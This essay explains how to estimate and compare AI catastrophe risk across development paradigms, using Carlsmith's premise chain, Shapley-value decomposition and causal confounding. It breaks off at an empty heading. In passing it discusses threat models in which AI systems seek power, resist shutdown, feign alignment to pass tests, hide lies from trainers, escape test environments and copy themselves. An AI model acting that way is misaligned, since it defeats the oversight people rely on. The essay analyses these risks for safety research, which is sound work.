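# Estimating how catastrophe risk differs between AI development paradigms with chains of conditional probabilities

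## What a premise chain is and what it means to condition one on a paradigm

Some people who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think it could lead to catastrophe, and a few of them have tried to estimate the probability. One way to do this is to list claims that must all be true for the catastrophe to happen. The estimator gives the first claim a probability, then gives each later claim a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true. The product of these probabilities is the estimated risk. Each claim is a premise, and the ordered list with its probabilities is a premise chain.

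The best-known chain of this kind gives a single risk estimate for advanced AI as a whole. But developers could build advanced AI in different ways, which may not be equally dangerous. To find how much the chance of catastrophe depends on which way they choose, we need a separate estimate for each, and the estimates must share enough premises for the difference between them to be meaningful.

### Conditional probability and the chain rule

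The numbers in a premise chain are subjective probabilities, which measure how confident a person is in a claim. Someone who gives a claim 20% is as confident in it as in drawing the one red ball from a bag of five. Estimators can't calculate a frequency from past AI catastrophes, so they have to base their confidence on whatever indirect evidence exists.

A conditional probability is a person's confidence in one claim, supposing that another is true. For example, a traveller changing trains might think there is a 20% chance that her first train runs late, and a 60% chance that she misses her connection if it does. The chance of both is then 60% of 20%, or 12%. This is the chain rule: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), where the bar means "given". The rule also holds exactly for a longer list of claims, as long as each claim's probability is conditional on all the claims before it.

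It is easy to multiply by the wrong probability. Suppose the traveller misses her connection on only one in a hundred trips when the first train is on time. She then misses it on about 13% of all her trips. Multiplying 20% by that 13% would give less than 3%, under a quarter of the right answer, because a late first train makes her much more likely to miss the connection.

She can also condition the whole calculation on another fact, such as the season. In winter, when delays are more common and longer, she might put lateness at 30% and a missed connection after a late train at 70%, which raises the product to 21%. Conditioning a premise chain on a way of building AI works the same way. That fact is added to the conditions of every probability in the chain, and it may change all of them, some of them or none.

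### Six premises and their product

The standard example of a premise chain about AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked how likely people are to permanently lose control of AI systems before 2070.

Carlsmith restricts the question to APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An advanced system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. A planning system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. A strategically aware system has a model good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. The Go-playing program AlphaGo counts as a planner under this definition, but it has no strategic awareness because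 its model covers only the game. Writing a good business plan on request does not by itself make a language model a planner, since the model may not be choosing its output to promote any objective. Carlsmith deliberately set the bar lower than "human-level AI" and accepted that some systems above it might pose little threat.

Carlsmith focuses on the danger of misaligned power-seeking. He calls behaviour misaligned when designers did not intend it and the fault lies in the system's objectives rather than its competence. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent but still aligned. Power helps with almost any objective, so Carlsmith expects capable planners with faulty objectives to tend to acquire money, computing capacity or influence, and to resist shutdown.

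He follows the philosopher Toby Ord in treating an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. In a power-seeking catastrophe, misaligned AI systems permanently disempower nearly all humans without anyone intending it, and the loss is bad enough to count as existential. The estimate excludes cases in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

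The table gives his premises in plain words, with his figures from 2021. The last column multiplies them as the chain goes along.

| Premise | What it claims | Probability, given the premises above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | By 2070, building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment | APS systems that avoid misaligned power-seeking in actual use are much harder to build than ones that do not avoid it but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
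| Harm | Some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned ways and do great damage, for example more than $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until nearly all humans have lost power for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith spends most of his effort on the middle four premises. His 65% for feasibility is a personal forecast, informed by other Open Philanthropy research and expert opinion, and he invites readers to substitute their own. He uses "incentives" broadly. If the cheapest way to make tables is out of flammable wood, there are incentives in his sense to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. So the incentives premise can hold even if nobody particularly wants strategic awareness in a product, as long as the cheapest way to make the product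 also produces strategic awareness.

The alignment premise is about how much harder it is to build safe APS systems than dangerous ones that are tempting enough to deploy. It could be false even if safe systems were quite hard to build, provided the dangerous ones were about as hard. It also concerns only what Carlsmith calls practical alignment, which means that a system does not seek power in misaligned ways on the inputs it will actually receive. Full alignment would require good behaviour on every physically possible input, which he thinks is very difficult. He gives the premise a probability of only 40%, partly because training that selects strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and partly because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment.

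He doubts the harm premise mainly because he expects smaller failures to come first and give people time to react. On disempowerment, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from the end of human control. He thinks the world might respond effectively at that point.

The product is a lower bound, since a power-seeking catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. For instance, someone might build and release APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such scenarios. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. He gave no new figures for the premises, so we can't tell which of his six judgements had changed.

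He used numbers because he thought they conveyed his beliefs better than phrases like "significant risk" and made disagreement more productive. A reader who finds 5% absurd can point to the row of the table they think is wrong. But he asks readers to treat the figures as very tentative. He did not think his premises were precise enough for a prediction market. His high-end guesses for the premises multiplied to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between roughly 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were salient. He also suspected that visions of the future this specific are generally wrong, and he worried that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already concerned about it.

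A gap of two or three percentage points between the estimated risks of two ways of building AI would be smaller than the day-to-day swing in one careful person's estimate. The gap might still be informative if a gloomy day raised both estimates together, but that has to be shown.

### What a development paradigm is

A development paradigm is a family of methods for building advanced AI. The dominant paradigm today starts with a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict text, and improves it by reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal strengthens successful behaviour. Developers might instead have systems learn mainly by interacting with an environment, and much less from human-written text. They might return to programming knowledge in by hand, as in older rule-based systems. Or they might copy the workings of a human brain into a computer, called brain emulation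 or mind uploading.

Google DeepMind's safety planning already depends on a view about which family will prevail. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's approach to preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches very highly skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Its first core assumption, "current paradigm continuation", is that present methods will remain, for the foreseeable future, the dominant way of making AI more capable. The paper defines those methods as scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn both into capability, and using algorithms that make the process more efficient. The paradigm also includes software that lets a language model use tools or act as an agent.

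Shah and colleagues consider two ways in which the assumption could fail. If present methods stopped yielding gains, AI progress would become very slow and their safety measures would be less needed. If a new paradigm displaced present methods, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to rethink the approach fundamentally. Much of the plan concerns how to get an accurate signal of whether an AI system's action is good or bad, and how to train the system on that signal. Such a signal is useful when training is what makes the system behave as it does, but it would be much less useful for a system whose rules an engineer had written by hand, or whose habits came from a particular person's brain.

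They expect continuity partly because increases in computation, data and algorithmic efficiency have driven past gains in capability. They find it plausible that all three will keep growing at recent rates for about five years and will keep improving capability. Rival paradigms also start at a disadvantage, because companies have invested enormous sums in infrastructure for present methods, a large workforce knows how to use them, and no alternative looks nearly as promising. They concede that the argument is not decisive and that the rising cost of computation could push investors towards alternatives. These considerations concern which paradigm is likely to arrive, and an estimator has to keep that question separate from which paradigm would be safer.

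The effectiveness of regulation also depends on the paradigm. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that existing rules would probably stay effective if pretraining, the initial stage of learning from huge datasets, remained the main source of progress, or if progress stalled. A different source of capability would require a new analysis of how the rules could work.

The boundary between paradigms is less clear than the word suggests. In *From AGI to ASI*, a later paper from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe that developers have already added further training stages, extra computation at the time of use, and tools to basic text prediction. They think today's paradigm may evolve fairly smoothly towards AGI as developers add components. They also list faults, including hallucinations (confident false statements) and weakness against malicious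 instructions hidden in a system's input, that might force a real break with training on pre-collected data.

How broadly a paradigm is defined determines which systems can be compared. Shah and colleagues use a definition wide enough to include systems that learn mostly by interaction, whereas Genewein and colleagues mention interactive learning as a possible paradigm shift. Under the wide definition, language models and interactive learners share one risk estimate, which averages over rather different systems. A narrower definition allows a separate estimate for each, but with less evidence behind it.

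### Where the paradigm enters the premises

Carlsmith did not condition his figures on a paradigm, but several of his reasons for them depend on one. He expects full alignment to be very difficult, especially "in a paradigm akin to current machine learning", where developers search for systems that score well on some measure without directly controlling or understanding the objectives those systems end up with. The 40% in the table is for practical alignment, but earlier in his report he says that this also seems harder to ensure when developers work by search, as they do in much of contemporary machine learning.

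He illustrates the problem with a maze. Developers train a system to reach the exit, and in every training maze a green arrow marks the exit. The system may learn to look for green arrows, and it would score perfectly until it met a maze with the arrow somewhere else. It would have learned the wrong objective even though the score measured exactly what the developers wanted. Evolution is a larger example, since it selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans use birth control.

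Developers who could write a system's objectives directly would avoid this trouble, which is a reason to give the alignment premise less than 40% in a hand-programmed paradigm. How much less is hard to say, because Carlsmith describes another difficulty that can also affect hand-written objectives. What a designer writes down or rewards is usually a proxy, which correlates with the desired result but isn't identical to it. In one experiment, a system rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat race course learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Carlsmith regards the core problem of controlling objectives as not specific to any method, so part of the 40% seems to come from machine learning and part from the task of controlling objectives itself. Comparing paradigms requires an estimate of that split, which he does not give.

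The probability of the incentives premise also depends on the method. Carlsmith gives the premise 80%, and most of the remaining 20% comes from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness are not very useful, because collections of specialised programs, or neural networks that do not plan in the relevant sense, could do the same tasks. A paradigm that produced cheap and capable specialists would therefore lower the 80%. Other methods would raise it. If data are scarce for most useful tasks, it may be most efficient to train a general planner first and then adapt it to each task. It is also hard to prevent a system trained on a large part of the internet's text from learning about its strategic situation.

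He recognises that specialisation is only partly reassuring. For example, a chief executive's job could be automated with several programs: one proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, and another checks whether human judges would find them legal and ethical. Together the programs would pursue the company's long-term profit, even though none does so alone, and the combined system may well be an APS system. An estimator who assigned a low probability to the incentives premise under "modular AI" would therefore have to say whether that condition applies to the individual programs or to the combined system.

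The premises are hard to apply to brain emulation as worded. Carlsmith models his idea of planning on human planning, so an emulated person would presumably count as a strategically aware planner from the start. But he defines misalignment by what designers intended, and an emulated person's objectives would come largely from a life that no designer planned. The estimator would have to decide whose intentions count before assigning the alignment premise a probability. If that decision makes the premise mean something different for emulations than for language models, the two risk estimates do not measure the same thing.

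### What a paradigm-specific estimate has to supply

A paradigm-specific risk is the probability of catastrophe given that the first APS-level systems come from a stated paradigm. Let M be the claim that such systems arrive by 2070 from that paradigm. The chain becomes

P(all six premises | M) = P(1 | M) × P(2 | 1, M) × … × P(6 | 1–5, M).

Feasibility is now certain, because M could not be true without it. The 65% drops out, and the other five figures multiply to about 7.9% if they are left unchanged. But the incentives figure should rise, because M also includes the fact that somebody has built an APS system, which is further evidence that there were incentives to do so. Each remaining figure needs its own argument about the paradigm in question, like the one based on the maze example for machine learning. Any risk outside the premises also needs a new estimate.

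The single 5% estimate cannot replace separate estimates for each paradigm, because it averages over the paradigms that might produce the first APS systems and the possibility that no such systems arrive by 2070. Suppose, with invented weights, that there is a 50% chance that the first APS systems by 2070 grow out of language models, a 10% chance that they come from a rival paradigm, and a 40% chance that none arrive. A risk of 10% under language models and 1% under the rival would average out to 5.1%, as would a risk of 8% under language models and 11% under the rival. The average is therefore the same whether the rival is a tenth as dangerous as language models or more dangerous than they are.

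## From two premise chains to a risk difference

To compare two paradigms, an estimator needs two premise chains that contain the same premises in the same order. Let F(d) mean that APS systems first become feasible through paradigm d. Let p₂(d) be the probability of the incentives premise given F(d), let p₃(d) be the probability of the alignment premise given F(d) and strong incentives, and so on down the list. The chain's estimate of the paradigm-specific risk is then

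R(d) = p₂(d) × p₃(d) × p₄(d) × p₅(d) × p₆(d).

As before, the feasibility premise drops out. But F(d) is weaker than the earlier condition that the systems have arrived, because a paradigm counts as their source once its methods make them feasible, even if nobody has built one. The weaker condition suits a comparison that uses Carlsmith's numbers, since his 80% for incentives assumes only feasibility.

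### How a paradigm could move each premise

Carlsmith expects strong incentives to build APS systems chiefly because they would be useful. But usefulness depends mainly on what people want done, which is much the same under every paradigm. The choice of paradigm therefore affects the incentives premise mostly through his two other reasons: a paradigm's techniques may make APS systems the most efficient option, and planning may emerge without anyone wanting it. An estimator who gives this premise very different probabilities under two paradigms has to show that their techniques differ greatly. They might differ in how likely they are to produce unwanted planning. Carlsmith thinks training a system to predict text could produce internal planning that its designers neither expect nor can detect. This seems less likely in a program that engineers assemble from hand-written parts, although he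 warns that such parts can also interact in unforeseen ways.

The alignment premise compares the difficulty of building safe systems with that of building dangerous ones that are still tempting to deploy, so a paradigm can affect it by changing either. If engineers could read a system's objectives directly, safe systems would be easier to build, and dangerous ones would be less tempting to deploy because tests would expose more of their faults. A dangerous system could pass such tests by pretending to be aligned. Carlsmith considers this possible but dependent on fairly specific conditions: the system's objectives must reach far enough into the future for deployment to matter, deployment must offer it enough benefit, and nobody must notice the deception. If a paradigm's systems pursued only short-term objectives, they would seldom meet those conditions.

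The harm premise depends on how people respond to what Carlsmith calls warning shots, cases in which weaker systems lie, break out of test environments or take resources without permission. Gradual progress leaves more time to learn from them. The premise also depends on how faults are corrected. Carlsmith points out that a system penalised for lying may learn to avoid only the lies its trainers would detect. This is a problem for any paradigm that corrects behaviour through rewards and penalties, but a smaller one where an engineer can find and delete the faulty rule. Carlsmith is also pessimistic because many organisations, some of them reckless, may be able to deploy APS systems. Fewer could do so if a paradigm needed enormous computing facilities.

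A misaligned system is more likely to disempower humanity if it can improve and copy itself. Carlsmith observes that if training a system took vast resources, improving it could take even more, which would slow its self-improvement. But a system that takes vast resources to train may need few to run. Once it obtained computing power, it could run many copies of itself, and he thinks the copies might coordinate better than groups of people do. An estimator would have to consider the resources needed for both training and running a system before deciding whether a paradigm makes disempowerment more or less likely.

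An estimator might also put the catastrophe premise below 95% for brain emulations, even if nobody had chosen to let them rule. Carlsmith mentions that someone might be more hopeful about a world run by AI systems if those systems were conscious, had satisfying lives or shared some human values. Emulations would be more likely than most software to meet each of these conditions.

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises hold, so an estimator should not count the same advantage in full twice. Suppose an estimator lowers the probability of the alignment premise because a paradigm's systems are easy to inspect. The harm premise then applies only to cases in which safe systems were much harder to build anyway. Inspection has probably helped less than expected in those cases, so it justifies a smaller reduction in the probability of the harm premise.

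### A worked example

The following example is only an illustration. Paradigm A uses Carlsmith's last five figures unchanged. Paradigm B is hypothetical, and its figures are invented. Its developers mostly combine specialised programs, which often do the job without strategic awareness and have objectives that are somewhat easier to inspect.

| Premise | Paradigm A | Paradigm B | A divided by B |
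|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | 80% | 50% | 1.60 |
| Alignment | 40% | 30% | 1.33 |
| Harm | 65% | 50% | 1.30 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| Product | 7.90% | 2.85% | 2.77 |

On these figures, the risk difference, R(A) − R(B), is 5.05 percentage points, or about five more chances in a hundred of catastrophe under A than under B. The risk ratio, R(A) / R(B), is 2.77, so catastrophe is a little under three times as likely under A.

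Changing a probability that both paradigms share changes the difference between their risks but not the ratio. Suppose someone puts the probability of disempowerment at 80% under both paradigms instead of 40%. The risks double to 15.8% and 5.7%, and the difference doubles to 10.1 percentage points, but the ratio is still 2.77. Two people can therefore agree that A is nearly three times as dangerous as B while disagreeing widely about the size of the difference. They need the difference to weigh a paradigm's danger against its benefits or costs, because a threefold ratio between two tiny risks may not justify much effort.

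The ratio depends on what the estimator assumes at the start of the chain. Suppose the chain starts once someone has built APS systems, and the estimator treats strong incentives as certain under both paradigms. A's risk rises to 9.9% and B's to 5.7%. The difference falls to 4.2 points and the ratio to 1.73. Much of B's apparent safety came from the chance that nobody would have a strong reason to build an APS system with it, and that chance no longer lowers the risk once someone has built one.

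### Dividing the gap among the premises

Logarithms can show how much each premise contributes to the gap between A and B. The overall ratio is the product of the ratios in the last column of the table, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The natural logarithms of 1.60, 1.33 and 1.30 are 0.470, 0.288 and 0.262, which add up to 1.020, the logarithm of 2.77. On this scale, incentives account for 46% of the gap, alignment for 28% and harm for 26%, regardless of the order of the premises. Disempowerment and catastrophe contribute nothing because their ratios are 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

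The risk difference is harder to divide. One method is to start with A's figures and replace them with B's one at a time, noting how far the risk falls at each step. If the incentives figure is replaced first, the risk drops from 7.90% to 4.94%, a fall of 2.96 points. If it is replaced last, the changes to alignment and harm have already lowered the risk to 4.56%, and it then drops to 2.85%, a fall of 1.71 points. In both cases the incentives figure goes from 80% to 50%, which cuts the risk by three-eighths, but that cut is more points when the risk is higher to begin with.

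Banks have the same problem when their forecasts of loan losses change. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, consider two runs of a forecasting system that differ in the loans, the economic scenario and the models. Analysts often replace one input at a time and rerun the system. The steps add up to the whole change in the forecast in any order, but each input's share depends on the order. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) makes the general point that a sequential division depends on how the parts are numbered. Switching the premises in the order of Carlsmith's list would credit the incentives premise with 2.96 points, the most it can receive, because it comes before the other premises that differ.

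The usual remedy is to average each premise's contribution over every possible order. The result is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a joint gain among the players of a game. Here the players are the three premises that differ, and there are six orders in which to switch them. Incentives goes first in two orders, second in two and last in two. When it goes second, it contributes 2.22 points if alignment has already changed and 2.28 if harm has. Its average contribution across the six orders is 2.31 points.

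| Premise | Points if switched first | Points if switched last | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | 2.96 | 1.71 | 2.31 |
| Alignment | 1.98 | 0.95 | 1.43 |
| Harm | 1.82 | 0.86 | 1.31 |
| Sum | 6.76 | 3.52 | 5.05 |

Only the last column adds up to the risk difference. The total is too large if we calculate the points each premise would take off if it changed first, and too small if we calculate them as if each changed last.

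Averaging has a formal justification. According to *Why did the distribution change?* (2021), the Shapley value is the only rule that meets a few fairness conditions. A player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing, two players who always add the same amount receive equal shares, and when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026), which applies the method to errors in loan-loss forecasts, also lists efficiency, which requires the shares to add up to the whole gap.

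In this example the averages are 46%, 28% and 26% of the difference, which match the logarithmic shares to the nearest percentage point because no premise differs much between the paradigms. If one premise differed tenfold and another twofold, the first would account for 77% of the gap using logarithms and 71% using averaging. An estimator should therefore say whether the shares divide the risk difference or the logarithm of the risk ratio.

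Switching three premises in every order produces eight combinations of figures, six of which mix A with B. Mei and Lin warn that the method works only if every such mixture is meaningful. A bank's new model, for example, may not run on its old data at all. A mixed premise chain will still produce a number, but that number may not describe any way of building AI. B's 30% for alignment assumes that strong incentives arose even though specialised programs usually do well under B. If we combine it with A's 80% for incentives, we apply alignment prospects from the unusual cases in which specialised programs fall short under B to a paradigm where APS systems are the normal choice.

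Mei and Lin recommend treating inputs that depend on each other in this way as one unit. Incentives and alignment together have a probability of 32% under A and 15% under B. As a unit they account for 3.71 points of the difference, and harm accounts for 1.34. These figures are close to the earlier 3.74 and 1.31, but they no longer show the separate contributions of incentives and alignment. Because grouping changes the answer, Mei and Lin advise choosing the groups before looking at the results.

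A premise can greatly affect the level of risk and contribute nothing to the gap between paradigms. Demographers make the same distinction when they compare two populations. Das Gupta (1993), in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for the US Census Bureau, shows how to divide the difference between two rates among the factors that are multiplied to give each rate, with examples such as the birth rates of Austria and Chile. The Census Bureau's overview of the manual points out that race might help to predict who is poor in a given year, while changes in a country's racial composition explain little of the change in its poverty rate between two years. In the same way, the disempowerment premise reduces the risk by more than half under both A and B but contributes nothing to the difference between them. Research on that premise could greatly improve the two risk estimates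 without changing their ratio, unless it found that the premise's probability differs between the paradigms.

### Checking the parts against the whole

An overall estimate averages over paradigms, so it has to agree with the same person's paradigm-specific risks:

P(all six premises) = P(F(A)) × R(A) + P(F(B)) × R(B) + …

with one term for each paradigm that could be the first to make APS systems feasible.

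Suppose an estimator thinks that, if APS systems become feasible, there is an 80% chance that they do so through A and a 20% chance that they do so through B. The weighted average of 7.90% and 2.85% is 6.9%, which conflicts with the overall risk of 7.9% given feasibility that Carlsmith's figures imply. The estimator could restore agreement by raising A's risk to 9.2%, which would increase the risk difference from 5.05 to 6.3 points and the ratio from 2.77 to 3.2. The estimator could instead raise B's risk, lower the overall estimate or change the weights. Choosing among these changes takes further argument, because the check shows only that the numbers are inconsistent.

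The example simplifies by applying Carlsmith's figures to A, since he did not condition them on a paradigm. They can be exactly right both for A and for APS systems as a whole only if A is nearly certain to come first, or if other paradigms happen to average the same risk.

The check constrains the likelier paradigm much more tightly. With an overall risk of 7.9% and an 80% chance that A comes first, A's risk cannot exceed 9.9%, the level at which A would account for all of the overall risk. B has only a 20% chance of coming first, so its risk could be as high as about 40%. The overall estimate therefore does little to narrow B's risk, which has to be estimated almost entirely from the arguments about B's own premises.

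The comparison must use the product of the premise probabilities under each paradigm. Averaging each premise separately with the 80% and 20% weights and then multiplying gives 6.6% instead of 6.9%, because strong incentives are more likely under A. Once we assume strong incentives, A's share rises from 80% to 86%, so A should get more weight in the average for alignment and still more in the average for harm. The paradigm is one of several underlying facts that can change the probabilities of many premises together.

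### Risk outside the premises

R(d) covers only catastrophes in which every premise is true. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a formula that keeps the remainder in view. They consider three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and the loss of meaningful human influence over the future. They divide the probability of reaching at least one of these outcomes into two parts:

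P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

E is the event that at least one of the outcomes occurs, and C is a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI. The two parts cannot overlap and together cover every case. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that anyone who drops the second part must explicitly assume that its probability is zero. They offer the formula as a bookkeeping method and put no numbers into it.

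Their C is a disaster that humanity might survive, so they multiply its probability by the chance that it leads to a permanent loss. A premise chain already ends with an existential catastrophe, so it doesn't need that extra factor. If we replace C with the event that all the premises hold, the total risk under paradigm d becomes

T(d) = R(d) + O(d),

where O(d) is the risk outside the premises. Its size depends on which catastrophes the estimator wants to include. If the question is limited to power-seeking catastrophe, O(d) covers cases such as a system that falls short of the APS definition but seeks power anyway, or a dangerous system that somebody deploys even though it doesn't look attractive. The percentage point or two that Carlsmith would add is for such cases. If the question is about every existential catastrophe from AI, O(d) also has to cover deliberate misuse and the gradual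 loss of human influence.

The chain can make a paradigm look safer than it is by leaving out gradual loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people and institutions handing over one decision after another to automated systems that seem more capable or reliable. Each transfer may be reasonable, but the institutions that could reverse them may slowly lose their expertise and alternatives. An organisation may keep the legal right to switch a system off but be unable to function without it. This can happen without any system seeking power and without a trillion-dollar accident. The harm premise is then false, so the chain assigns the process no risk, even if it ends with humans permanently sidelined.

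If B's specialised programs are cheap and dependable, people may readily hand over decisions to them, so the features that lower the risk inside B's chain could raise the risk outside it. If O(A) is 2% and O(B) is 4%, both invented figures, the totals are 9.9% and 6.85%, the difference shrinks to 3.05 points and the ratio falls to 1.45. If O(B) were instead a little over 7%, the paradigms would be equally dangerous. We can't rule that out from the chain alone, because none of its five figures measures how readily people would come to depend on B.

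Risk from routes outside the chain lowers the ratio even when it is the same under both paradigms. Adding 2 points to both A and B leaves the difference at 5.05 points but reduces the ratio from 2.77 to 2.04. So an estimator who reports only the ratio must be fairly sure that the risk from outside the chain is small compared with the smaller of the two risks.

A related mistake is to judge a paradigm by a single conditional probability. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a safety measure might prevent mainly the catastrophes from which people could recover. The catastrophes that still happened would then be worse on average, even though total risk had fallen. In a premise chain, a paradigm might make minor power-seeking failures easy to prevent, which would lower the harm figure from 65% to 30%, but leave failures that were harder to contain, which would raise the disempowerment figure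 from 40% to 60%. The product of the two would fall from 26% to 18%, though someone who looked only at the second figure would think the paradigm had become more dangerous.

### Why a fixed end date mixes slowness with safety

Carlsmith estimates the risk by 2070 and says that a later date would raise his figures. An end date makes a forecast easier to settle, but it can make a slower paradigm look safer in a comparison. For example, a paradigm could have the same last five figures as A but only a 20% chance of making APS systems feasible by 2070, instead of Carlsmith's 65%. The full chain would then give it a risk of 1.6%, about a third of A's 5.1%, even though its systems would be just as dangerous as A's once people could build them.

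The worked example leaves out the first premise because assuming that APS systems are feasible removes most of this effect. Some of it remains, however. Suppose A makes APS systems feasible in 2035 and a slower paradigm does so in 2065. If the estimator still stops counting in 2070, A has 35 years to cause a disaster and the slower paradigm has five. If A's 7.9% risk built up evenly over its 35 years, an equally dangerous paradigm would have a risk of only about 1.1% over its five. The later premises would seem less likely under the slower paradigm because they had less time to come true.

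The remedy is to count the same number of years from the date of feasibility under each paradigm, or to set no end date. The figures for A and B should be read as allowing equal time for each. The length of the period also matters for the disempowerment premise, that people lose power permanently, because failure to recover by a given date does not prove that recovery is impossible, as Sienicki and Sienicki note. An estimator who means "still disempowered after 30 years" should word the premise that way under both paradigms.

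Delay may still be valuable. A slower paradigm gives people now alive more years without the danger, and it may give researchers time to solve problems that would otherwise raise the alignment figure, so the risk depends on when the systems arrive as well as how they are built. An estimator can report the delay separately, for example as the probability that each paradigm makes APS systems feasible by 2040, 2055 and 2070. Those probabilities help a government decide how urgently to prepare. A developer asking whether one kind of system is easier to control than another needs to know the risk from each kind once it is feasible, which a single figure for 2070 doesn't show.

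## Learning which paradigm arose versus choosing one

A forecaster who learns that the first APS systems came from paradigm A learns about both the systems and the world that produced them. If companies already rely on A, its success suggests that APS systems came early, perhaps before researchers had solved the hardest alignment problems. A government that chose A over B would not get this kind of evidence from its own decision.

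Each paradigm-specific risk in the worked example is the probability of catastrophe given that we learn the paradigm arose. The risk under choice is the probability of catastrophe if somebody decided to bring the paradigm about. It can be higher or lower than the first, so the difference in risk between two paradigms can change.

### Conditioning and intervening

Doctors have the same problem with hospital records. Suppose they give one kidney-stone treatment mainly to patients with large stones, which are harder to cure. Those patients may recover less often than others even if their treatment is the better one. *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (2018) uses this example to distinguish the recovery rate among patients who got a treatment from the rate if doctors gave it to every patient. The difference between the two rates is called confounding, and stone size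 is the confounder because it affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a way to reason about such cases. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) uses diagrams, with arrows running from causes to their effects, to work out whether a researcher's assumptions are enough to find a causal effect without an experiment. In Pearl's notation, P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y if we observe that X = x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is its probability if someone sets X to x. Setting X removes the arrows that point into it. *Causality, mediation and time* stresses that nothing else in the system changes.

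*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) includes an extreme case in which X and Y are both exact copies of a hidden cause. If that cause has a 10% chance of being present, observing X makes Y certain, while forcing X to occur leaves the probability of Y at 10%.

Four likely confounders for AI paradigms are the arrival date of APS systems, the number of competing developers, regulation and spare computing power. If APS systems arrive within a few years, they will probably come from methods that companies use now, and researchers will have had little time to make them safe. Strong competition favours a paradigm that gives quick results and pushes developers to deploy systems before testing them properly. A strict government might ban systems that nobody can inspect, which would make an inspectable paradigm more likely to arise, and would probably also supervise the systems it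 allowed closely. Abundant computing power favours methods that need a lot of it, and would also let an escaped system run more copies of itself.

Facts about which algorithms work can also act as confounders. If brain emulation comes first, that is evidence that other kinds of AI were hard to build, so the emulations will probably have few rivals for some time. But if a government made emulation come first by rushing its development, the other kinds would be no harder to build.

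Premise chains can contain this kind of confounding too. Someone who imagines paradigm A arising may picture a hurried race between companies, and her probabilities for the alignment and harm premises will then partly reflect the race.

### An example with the arrival date

In the following invented example, APS systems are equally likely to arrive early or late, and B arises whenever A does not.

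| Arrival | Chance that A arises | Risk under A | Risk under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 12% | 6% |
| Late | 20% | 4% | 2% |

A arises in half of all cases, and 80% of those cases are early. If we learn that A arose, the risk is therefore 80% of 12% plus 20% of 4%, or 10.4%. When B arises, 20% of cases are early, so its risk is 20% of 6% plus 80% of 2%, or 2.8%. The observed difference is 7.6 percentage points and the ratio is 3.7.

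Now suppose a government chooses the paradigm without knowing or affecting the arrival date. Early and late arrival remain equally likely under either choice, so the risk is 8% under A and 4% under B. The difference is 4 percentage points and the ratio is 2, the same as in each row of the table. The other 3.6 points of the observed difference arise because A tends to come early, when either paradigm is more dangerous.

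The general formula is

P(catastrophe | do(A)) = Σ P(catastrophe | A, z) × P(z),

where z stands for each possible value of the confounder and Σ means that we add up the results. *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* gives this formula for cases in which the researcher has measured every direct cause of the variable to be set. That is a demanding condition. If an estimator simplified each of the four confounders to two values, there would be 16 kinds of world, and she would need 32 risk figures instead of the four in the table.

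Confounding can even reverse the comparison. If A arose in 10% of early cases and 90% of late ones, the observed risks would be 4.8% for A and 5.6% for B. A would seem safer than B, although it is twice as dangerous at either date.

The answer also depends on why A and early arrival go together. The calculation above assumes that other forces, such as investment, determine the date, and that the date then affects which paradigm arises. But A might cause early arrival because it is quick to develop. Suppose choosing A gives an 80% chance of early arrival and choosing B gives a 20% chance. Every probability in the table stays the same, but the difference under choice is now the full 7.6 points, because a government that chooses A also makes early arrival more likely. The estimator can't tell from the table whether the date affects the paradigm or the paradigm affects the date, and has to decide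 this separately. Both are probably partly true of real paradigms, in which case the difference under choice would be between 4 and 7.6 points.

The estimator also has to specify the decision. *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?* (2019) examines what it means in practice to set a variable such as obesity when studying its effect on cancer. In the models it analyses, acting on a cause of the variable gives the same result as setting the variable directly if the cause affects the outcome only through that variable. AI policies rarely meet this condition. A subsidy for B and a ban on A could both make B come first, but the ban might also drive work on A into secret laboratories, where it could be more dangerous.

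### When other paradigms follow the first

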